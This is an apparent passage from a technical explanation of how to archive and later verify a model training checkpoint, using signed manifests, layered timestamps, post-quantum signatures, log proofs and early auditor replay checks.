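The package should contain the manifest, the original signature, timestamp A, the log's proofs and witness signatures, and every certificate and public key needed to check them. Before sealing it, the trainer should verify the original signature and hash all 30 files, since errors will be much harder to resolve in 2035. Timestamps B and C should use post-quantum signatures. If no suitable authority offers them, the trainer can publish the package's hash in a newspaper, which dates the package without any signature.

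In 2035, a verifier works backwards:

1. Check timestamp C with an algorithm that is still sound.
2. Check timestamp B. C shows that B existed in 2030, before its certificate expired.
3. Check the two post-quantum signatures and the original P-256 signature. B shows that all three existed by January 2027.
4. Check timestamp A and the log entry, and confirm that the trainer hadn't revoked the key by June 2025.
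5. Hash the 30 files and compare them with the manifest.

The 19 months before timestamp B are the weakest part. The package alone can't show that the P-256 signature dates from 2025, because the trainer could have made it in January 2027. Timestamp A and the log entry have to establish the date. If the authority and the log also used P-256, someone who could already break it in 2026 might have forged both the timestamp and the entry. Copies of the log that other people saved in 2025 would expose the forgery, because the entry wouldn't be in them.

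If the trainer does nothing until 2035, the original signature will still verify, but it may no longer count as evidence. Buyers who downloaded the checkpoint in 2025 and kept its hash could still vouch for the files, if someone trusts their records.

Replay checks become impractical sooner than signature checks, because the GPUs and software needed for an exact replay may be hard to find in ten years. An auditor should therefore replay the sampled segments soon after training and sign the result, so that the trainer can add it to the package.
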